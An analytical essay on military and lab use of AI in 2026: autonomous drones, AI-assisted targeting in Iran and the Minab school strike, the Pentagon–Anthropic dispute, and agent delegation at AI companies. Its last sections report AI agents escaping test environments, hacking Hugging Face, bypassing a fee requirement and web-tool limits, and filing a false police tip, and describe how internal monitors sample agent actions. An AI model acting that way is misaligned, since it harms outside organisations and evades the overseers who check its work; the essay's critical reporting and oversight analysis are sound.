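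McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will completely displace human targeting. The GZERO interview partly supports that fear because it describes human confirmation more as a safety measure than as an ethical commitment. If the army keeps a person involved mainly because the software misidentifies soldiers, its reason for doing so will weaken as the software improves.

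### The report from Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had killed people without human oversight, citing Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He said that in a one-time test around mid-2024, ten quadcopters flew several kilometers to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. They then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they searched for targets and attacked without a person approving each strike. Two Russian soldiers reportedly died.

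Two days after the report, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) said that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings. That word is too strong, because Kokhanovskyy was the source of the claim and nobody else has publicly confirmed it. The journal's longer August article, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), is more careful and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't.

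Kokhanovskyy is well placed to know about such a test, and the claim is technically plausible, because attacking anything that looks like a person or vehicle in an area with no friendly troops is easier than telling the two armies apart. But he also has a stake in the debate. He wants Ukraine to relax its rules, and he is developing a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step.

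SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but in mid-2024 Russia was attacking around Chasiv Yar. The test may have taken place during a local counterattack, or the date may be wrong. And if the drones had cut their communications, someone must have learned about the deaths another way, such as from a second drone filming overhead. Until that evidence is public, the test is best treated as a credible claim by one person with a stake in it.

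Even if the test happened, a single test would not mean that Ukraine had adopted such weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that one academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test must have shown that keeping people involved works better. That is possible, but the army could equally have stopped for legal or diplomatic reasons, or because the drones were too expensive.

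Ukraine's stated policy is that a person decides on each strike. Small Wars Journal's August article says Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, but this can't be literally true, because the Defense Ministry openly tests and buys drones that fly the final stage themselves. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, which fits the ministry's position better. It also reports that officials were discussing with defense companies how to loosen the rule. CSIS found that Ukrainian law did not define autonomous weapons, so it is unclear how binding the rule is or who would enforce it.

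### Russia's drones

Russia has moved in the same direction at a similar speed. It began developing autonomous guidance in 2023, according to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed attack drone with a camera and AI module to June 2025. That October, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a drone that Frontliner says can identify and select its own targets. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, October 2026) reported that Russia's Geran drones can navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, which makes jamming satellite signals less effective against them.

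Most of this information comes from Ukrainians, who have reasons to emphasize the threat. They also have the wreckage, which is good evidence of what the drones contain but weaker evidence that a drone chose its own target on a particular flight.

Russia was not much slower than Ukraine to adopt machine guidance, even though nobody was threatening to conquer it (its leaders have sometimes called the war existential). This suggests that fear for national survival was probably not the main reason for adoption, and that jamming, cheap computers and the need to match an enemy explain a good deal. The computers in Russia's systems cost about $100, around the same as a Ukrainian guidance module.

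Russia also seems less concerned about whom its drones kill. On December 2, 2026, it struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones. Over 48 hours it sent roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at the city in daylight, when they are easier to shoot down. The analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, thinks the attacks also served to calibrate the drones' optical guidance, and that Russia studied the results in residents' online videos. If so, Russia gets fast feedback by testing its drones on a populated city. Because the people running the tests disregard civilian deaths, they have little reason to wait for a more reliable drone.

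## The US military's push to adopt AI in 2026

Ukraine adopted machine guidance while Russian troops held part of its territory. No enemy was threatening to conquer the United States in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to weigh the risks of AI "as if we were at war". Seven weeks later the United States was at war with Iran, and US forces used AI to help choose targets from the first day.

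### The January strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy to turn the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, into an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

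The strategy doesn't define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behavior matches what people want from it, while officials often use it for agreement between offices. Hegseth may have been accepting that some AI systems would behave in ways nobody intended, or only that some offices would object. The surrounding passage is about learning quickly and measuring adoption, which fits either reading.

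In terms of the simple model, Hegseth was claiming that the benefit of fielding tools early outweighs the harm that faulty ones do before somebody notices. That may be true of a chatbot that drafts routine emails, because a mistake does little harm and the user will often see it. It is much less obviously true of software that helps direct air strikes. The claim in the strategy covers both uses, with no figures for either.

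Hegseth backed the claim with rules. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office must get the latest AI models to troops within 30 days of their public release. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes rules on contracts, hiring, data sharing and security approval, as well as testing and certification. Officials who refuse the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days.

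The strategy also set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader and six months to produce a first demonstration. One, Agent Network, is supposed to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.) Another, GenAI.mil, gives the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models.

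Managers must report monthly on how quickly they deploy these tools. The AI office also measures how much people use each system and how much it helps their mission, and these figures largely determine which systems get more money. None of the measures Hegseth named is an error rate. "Mission impact" could include errors, but a manager who needs a good score has little reason to look for them. Ukraine's system of awarding points for confirmed hits has the same weakness.

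The strategy calls for feedback from users "within days not years". This is its best argument for moving fast, since finding faults quickly can justify fielding a tool on weaker evidence. But somebody has to look for the faults, and the Pentagon had recently cut the staff who looked for some of the worst ones. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that in 2025 the administration ended a program to reduce civilian harm. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, went from ten people working on civilian harm to one.

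### The June memorandum

On June 5 President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden administration memorandum and told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed.

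NSPM-11 also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and gave the National Security Agency, the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days to propose standard methods for testing them. It calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Hegseth had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and must now review it every year. *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that the update could radically change the American approach. NSPM-11 doesn't specify whether the new policy should be looser or stricter, but it calls for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command.

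Other provisions require agencies to make sure that no AI supplier can disable a system that troops depend on, or significantly change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. By then the Pentagon had been in an open dispute with the AI supplier Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, for more than three months.

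### Users and demonstrations

By the end of April, GenAI.mil had more than a million users, who had built over 100,000 agents with a tool called Agent Designer. The Radical's *Pentagon Soldiers Vibe-Code 100,000 Combat AI Agents* (2026) attributes these figures to a speech by Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer. The article is a hostile account on a little-known website, so the figures need better confirmation.

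If the figures are right, GenAI.mil had reached about a third of the Pentagon's staff. That is rapid adoption, but the figures don't measure how much people relied on the answers, since someone who tried the chatbot once may count the same as someone who uses it every day. The figure for agents is even harder to interpret. The website lists them as "combat" agents, but office workers can use the tool too, and the total may include agents that someone built in an afternoon and never ran again.

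The pace-setting projects seem to have gone less well. Their first demonstrations were due by July 9, but Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the Pentagon missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August. Hegseth had asked project leaders to show their progress to senior officials, not to the public, so some demonstrations may have taken place in private. Still, the missed deadline suggests that waiving rules was not enough to make the projects move as fast as he wanted.

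### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. Central Command used Claude inside the Maven Smart System, which had grown far beyond its original use with drone video. Kane and Chaudhry write that Claude and Maven generated and prioritized about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the pace of operations was more than double that at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary critical of the campaign, puts the total at 13,500 and says Maven supported almost all of them.

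A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but people could have spent longer than that checking each one. Many of them were working at the same time, and planners had probably prepared part of the list before the war. To know how carefully people checked the targets, we would need to know how many reviewers looked at each one and for how long.

Accounts of what the software did also differ. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest". The accounts may differ mostly in wording, since the 18th Airborne Corps had used "points of interest" during the war in Ukraine to avoid saying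 "targets".

Pentagon officials stress that Maven can't select or remove a target on its own and that commanders decide on every strike. Formally, the military relied on the software but did not delegate authority to it. In practice, it could have delegated authority if commanders approved, without checking, nearly everything the software ranked highly.

In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, praised AI tools for helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By July he had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This criticizes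 the leaders more than the software. Even if Maven had found every target correctly, the war might still have gone badly. But the outcome shows why the Pentagon shouldn't judge a targeting tool by how many targets it produces.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. Death counts range from 156 to 182, the higher figure coming from Iranian state media. The US military had not officially accepted responsibility by late September, though Cooper testified that the deaths "correlated" with an American attack. Officials have also told several news organizations that American forces were responsible.

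The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its compound. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall had separated the two sites by 2016. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting about an unpublished Pentagon investigation, reports that the images also showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. Some analysts noticed the change, but the main targeting database still listed the school as a military site. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Letter re Minab* (2026), which relies on press reports, says one analyst had noted the change as early as 2019. If so, the military had about seven years to correct the record before the strike.

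Commanders also had warnings much closer to the Minab school strike. In July, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that their intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings appeared in the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

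Reports disagree about how much AI was to blame for the Minab school strike. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted sources who held people responsible, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. In September, Bloomberg's sources listed heavy reliance on AI, old records and compressed timelines among the causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he thought a person had made the final decision.

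All of these accounts could be true. Analysts may have failed to correct a database, leading Maven to recommend a target that a commander then approved. If CNN's sources are right, though, this was not ordinary automation bias, because the commanders accepted the recommended target but ignored a computer's warning that would have slowed them down.

Maven may still have contributed by letting commanders process so many targets that rechecking old ones seemed like an obstacle. But a slower process might have missed the error too, since the record had been wrong for years. Investigators could learn more by examining every target that carried the same warning. If many of those records were wrong, commanders took a large risk by ignoring the warnings, whatever part AI played.

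Within a week, the first two stages of the Pentagon's standard damage assessment indicated that the United States had hit the school. The third stage, a full review of the intelligence, almost always follows a noteworthy strike, but nobody had ordered it by early July. A separate investigator submitted a report in April, and Central Command held on to it. Cohen's sources said that only a few officers could see the investigators' interview findings, although commanders who were still choosing targets could have used them.

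A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage and took longer because the failures went back years. Cohen's sources suspected a different motive. The year before, a third-stage review had undercut Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The White House was furious, and the head of the agency that wrote the review later lost his job. We can't tell which explanation is right, but firing people after bad news discourages others from reporting it. Submarine captains in 1942 hid what they knew about their torpedoes for a similar reason.

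By September, Central Command had worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) in The Yeshiva World, another outlet relaying Bloomberg. The software can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether civilians use a building. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a similar proposal, in which software would check targets against public services such as Google Maps and pass anything odd to a person.

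These are good uses of AI, because a program can recheck thousands of addresses without getting tired. But Maven still can't correct the official database, and commanders who bypassed one warning can bypass another. Requiring a named analyst to recheck any outdated record before anyone may approve the target would help more than adding another alert. The military also needs to check what it hit. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides.

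### The Army's cyber agents

Maven proposes targets and then waits for a person, but the Army is considering AI agents that would not have to. For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) obtained documents that Army Cyber Command had sent to potential contractors about ECHOTRIBBLE, a mainly offensive program. Its agents would "autonomously navigate infrastructures", meaning an enemy's computer networks, and identify and neutralize targets there. Neutralizing a target could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it.

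These are plans to delegate authority, and they don't show that the Army has done so. In August Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said that people still made all decisions about risk and that the Army had not "turned any agents loose" to make them, according to DefenseScoop. He also said the command's biggest lesson was that it had to decide how much risk to accept from agents, Breaking Defense reported. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the Army wanted defensive agents to respond to hackers alongside a human operator, or "perhaps in the future, even autonomously", DefenseScoop reported from the same conference.

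The case for delegation is much stronger in defense than in attack. Hackers who use AI may move through a network faster than a person can respond, just as a ballistic missile may arrive faster than a Patriot crew can react. If an agent wrongly disconnects one of the Army's own computers, the Army will probably notice and can usually reverse the mistake. In an attack, the Army often chooses when to begin, so a person has more time to approve the target. The Army also knows less about what it is damaging. An agent that deletes the wrong files from a foreign network may harm a hospital or a power company, and the Army might never find out.

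David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI systems a mandate to neutralize threats is "incredibly dangerous". Recent evidence supports some of his concern. Several leading AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organizations. In one case, an OpenAI model attacked the machine learning company Hugging Face. A rule that ECHOTRIBBLE's agents may attack only enemy systems would also have the problem Patriot had, because the agents would help decide which systems belong to the enemy.

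### Whether the Pentagon can test what it fields

The 30-day rule for new models has a sensible purpose. AI models improve so quickly that a force using last year's model may be accepting errors the current one wouldn't make. The old approval process suited software that stayed the same for years. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the strategy, think many of the barriers it removed were "long overdue for removal".

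Kane and Chaudhry object that the Pentagon removed barriers without building what it needs to use AI well, such as trained people, computing infrastructure and teams that can evaluate new models. On May 1, the Pentagon increased the number of authorized suppliers of frontier AI on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry say it did not add evaluators or lawyers to match. Without more of both, they expect AI to stay confined to a few enthusiastic offices. Giving everyone a chatbot is much easier than changing how a headquarters works, so their prediction could still hold even though GenAI.mil has a million users.

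They also argue that rushed testing could slow adoption. If nobody knows how a model fails, users find out for themselves, stop trusting it and work around it. Analysts in Somalia did this when they disconnected Maven's first algorithms. But the 18th Airborne Corps kept using Maven when it failed in the snow in Ukraine. Soldiers may put up with a faulty tool if they need it urgently and can see it improving.

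Some of their evidence is weaker, including the results they cite from HalluLens, an April 2025 test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those models are now well out of date, and a model that answers trivia badly from memory may do much better when it summarizes reports it has been given.

Kane and Chaudhry are also too harsh on NSPM-11. They say it mandates deployment within a month and names no office responsible for making sure AI is safe. The 30-day rule comes from Hegseth's strategy, and the published text of NSPM-11 doesn't repeat it. The memorandum does name officials to write testing standards, but it doesn't say who will run the tests or guarantee money for them, so the main criticism still stands.

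The Pentagon can test new models without delaying every release. The makers of the proximity fuze tested a tenth of each day's output while the factories kept running. The Pentagon could likewise maintain a large set of old targeting problems with known answers, including some with outdated records like Minab's, and test each new model on them. Thirty days may be enough to run these tests if the problems and the people are ready beforehand, but it is too little time to design the tests from scratch.

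### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The January strategy required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept that condition. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

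The Iran war began two days after the refusal, and Claude helped find targets. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Because the Pentagon was still relying on Claude in combat, Anthropic's supporters can argue that the risk can't have been very urgent. The Pentagon's supporters can reply that this reliance made the company's influence more dangerous.

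The government argues that elected leaders and the commanders who answer to them should decide how the military fights, within the law. Otherwise, a private company could veto a military operation or change a model that troops were depending on.

Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. It also says Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's view that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

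The dispute involves both the supplier's contract terms and its technical control over the model. A contract that forbids certain uses restricts the military, but it doesn't let the supplier switch anything off in the middle of a battle. A supplier with the power to alter or disable the model could do that, and any government would want protection against it. The Pentagon's security argument is therefore stronger against technical control than against contract terms. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could buy from someone else, as it arranged to do in May, without declaring Anthropic a risk.

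Anthropic's position has a weakness too. A developer may know better than a general how its model fails, which is a good reason to share test results and warn against some uses, but a weaker reason for the developer to make the final decision on what an elected government may do. But if suppliers can't set limits, someone else has to. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare limited the authority the military could delegate to its model, and the Pentagon could not change that limit by itself. Without the ban, the main limits are the law and Directive 3000.09, and Hegseth can rewrite the directive.

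On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, finding that it had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation made under a different law, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The panel's ruling still stood in mid-November.

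## How AI companies hand work to their own agents

An AI company uses the tool it sells to build the next version, whereas the US Navy's torpedo station made weapons for other people to fire. Anthropic is the best-documented example because in 2026 it began to publish measurements of how much of its work Claude does. It has given Claude a growing share of its engineering and research, although it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare.

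### Rivals, investors and less careful developers

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that slowing AI development would probably be good if companies could do it effectively, but they worry that a slowdown would instead let "the least cautious actors" catch up. They expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. They think a pause by one company would achieve much less because another would take the lead.

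Believers in military revolutions make the same case for moving first, and that case may be right. But every developer can regard itself as the careful one and use the argument to justify carrying on. Nobody can yet test Anthropic's stated willingness to pause, because no system exists for verifying that others have paused. Favaro and Clark point out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

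Money adds to the pressure because revenue pays for the computing power to train the next model, so a company that loses customers also loses some of its means of catching up. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

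Competitive pressure directly affects how much work an AI company gives to agents. If agents make research twice as fast, a company that insists on people doing every step will fall behind rivals that use agents by a year's work every year. This pressure isn't strictly existential, since a company whose revenue grows tenfold in a year is not about to close.

### From suggesting code to changing live systems

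Early chatbots suggested short pieces of code that a person had to copy into a file to use. Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025, could edit files and run the code itself. Before then, Claude had written a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase. By May 2026, it was writing more than 80%.

Claude soon wrote code faster than people could review it. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer check each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is useful because skilled engineers had missed those bugs. But engineers had also written that code, so the test doesn't show how well Claude finds mistakes in its own code. Claude may have the same blind spots when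 it reviews code as when it writes it, just as the Navy's depth recorder had the same error as the torpedo.

Agents also run experiments. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, but the comparison between models is fair because they had the same task.

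Choosing the next experiment is harder to hand over. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the models' answers with the researcher's choices. The best model beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. An agent in charge of the research would face both kinds of moment without knowing which was which.

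Some agents act on systems that are already running. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude traced the crashes to one debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days. Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is a weaker safeguard on running systems, because a wrong change can do damage before anyone reviews it.

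### What the 90% and 26% figures mean

Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, counting scripts and experiments. A narrower measure includes only lines merged into production that Anthropic could trace to Claude. That share was more than 80% in May 2026, though the tracing has gaps. The remaining lines also include code that other software generated, so people typed less than 20%.

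In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

An engineer who merges eight times as much code will struggle to read all of it line by line. For most of the code, human supervision now probably means setting the task, letting software check the result and looking closely only when something seems wrong.

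The other widely quoted figure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic published the estimate in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026; roughly "Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D"), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude rated how automated it was, on a scale from no AI to fully autonomous.

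"Claude leads" means that Claude took a broad request and did most of the task, and a person approved the result, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress. No category was fully autonomous, so people at Anthropic nominally still made the final decision. But the rating doesn't measure how long they spent reviewing the results or how often they rejected them.

Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff. The two matched in 59% of cases and differed by no more than one level in 97%. The 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because more than 90% of the work fell into two neighboring levels, "AI collaborates" and "AI leads". A rater who put every task in "AI collaborates" would probably also have come within one level almost every time. Two members of staff who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so the 26% is a rough estimate whoever does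 the rating. The rise since February is more convincing, provided Anthropic used the same method throughout.

### METR's assessment

The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

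METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Test scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
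| The same scores, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Test scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |

Anthropic may have been behind its rivals in 2025, in which case some of its later progress was catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or rivals may have tuned their earlier models to do well on these tests, which would make 1.4 too low.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of the benefit came from AI helping researchers. Agents could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training entirely on their own, though researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

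Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. This is plausible because a description of what speeds up research would be valuable to a competitor. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the 80% figure, and secrecy about Maven's error rates prevents outside checks in the same way.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. In its next public report, in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. In that version, the company put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and thought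 this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either, so "about two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been passed, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds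 its own successor.)

There is much less evidence about OpenAI and Google. Both have worked with METR on pilot risk assessments, and METR has tested the systems that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, so OpenAI's agents clearly do enough work to need monitoring. METR also investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. In November, Globaia was still waiting to see whether other companies would publish measures like Anthropic's. Without those measures, nobody can tell from public evidence whether Anthropic delegates more than its rivals or only reports more.

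### How closely people supervise agents

Most published measurements of supervision count how much an agent does between human messages. Anthropic (2025) studied its own engineers and researchers in August 2025. In figures that the consulting site OwnYourAI reproduces, Claude Code's longest run of actions per session without human intervention rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2 between February and August. Human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though the tasks became harder.

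The figures show only that Claude got less oversight, though Anthropic took them as evidence that it needed less. The models improved over those six months while the staff became more used to them, so the figures don't distinguish well-founded trust from the kind of complacency that Tesla's president described with Autopilot.

A larger Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a user knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. That is reassuring, because someone who knows the subject is better able to judge the result. By contrast, the Army gave its automated Patriot system to less experienced crews.

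Few users leave an agent alone for long. Another Anthropic study, quoted on the website Ftrain, found that only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because an agent may finish five hours of human work in much less time. But the Anthropic study also found that users interrupt Claude and that Claude stops to ask questions, so people were supervising agents more closely in practice than they would in a laboratory test.

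None of these figures measures how often users turn off an agent's requests for permission to act, or how often they approve them unread. A company could find out by planting a few harmful requests, much as the West Point experiment planted wrong answers.

Reliance is also making the benefits of AI harder to measure. When METR (2026) repeated its trial of how much AI speeds up experienced programmers, it found that the trial was missing tasks on which the programmers expected AI to help most, and probably some of the keenest AI users. METR therefore thinks its estimate of the speedup is likely too low. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed to these gaps.

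### Monitors and the false police tip

About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August 2026, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. One automated monitor checks every action before it happens, mainly to prevent fast and irreversible harm, such as an agent copying a model out of the company. It blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. People review each blocked action within a week.

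A second monitor reads the records afterwards, looking for slower kinds of harm. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand. Software then ranks them, and about 50 reach a human reviewer. If these figures are right, people read between one in a million and one in two million transcripts. That could be enough if the software puts the right ones at the top, but a fault the software doesn't recognize may never reach a person.

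On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Claude had also bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach restricted data, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic told the agencies and the White House, judged the real-world impact minimal, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

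Field feedback worked as it should here, because the company took authority away from its own product and told the public why. But the feedback came late for at least one outside organization. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and it took two months to detect and report it.

Two months is short compared with the 21 months the Navy took to fix its torpedoes. But torpedo crews knew they had fired a torpedo, while the police had no reason to suspect that an AI model in a company's test had written the tip, so they could not have reported the fault to Anthropic. The police had marked the tip as spam, which limited the harm, but Anthropic had no control over that. If agents identified themselves when they submitted forms, recipients could complain to the right company within days.

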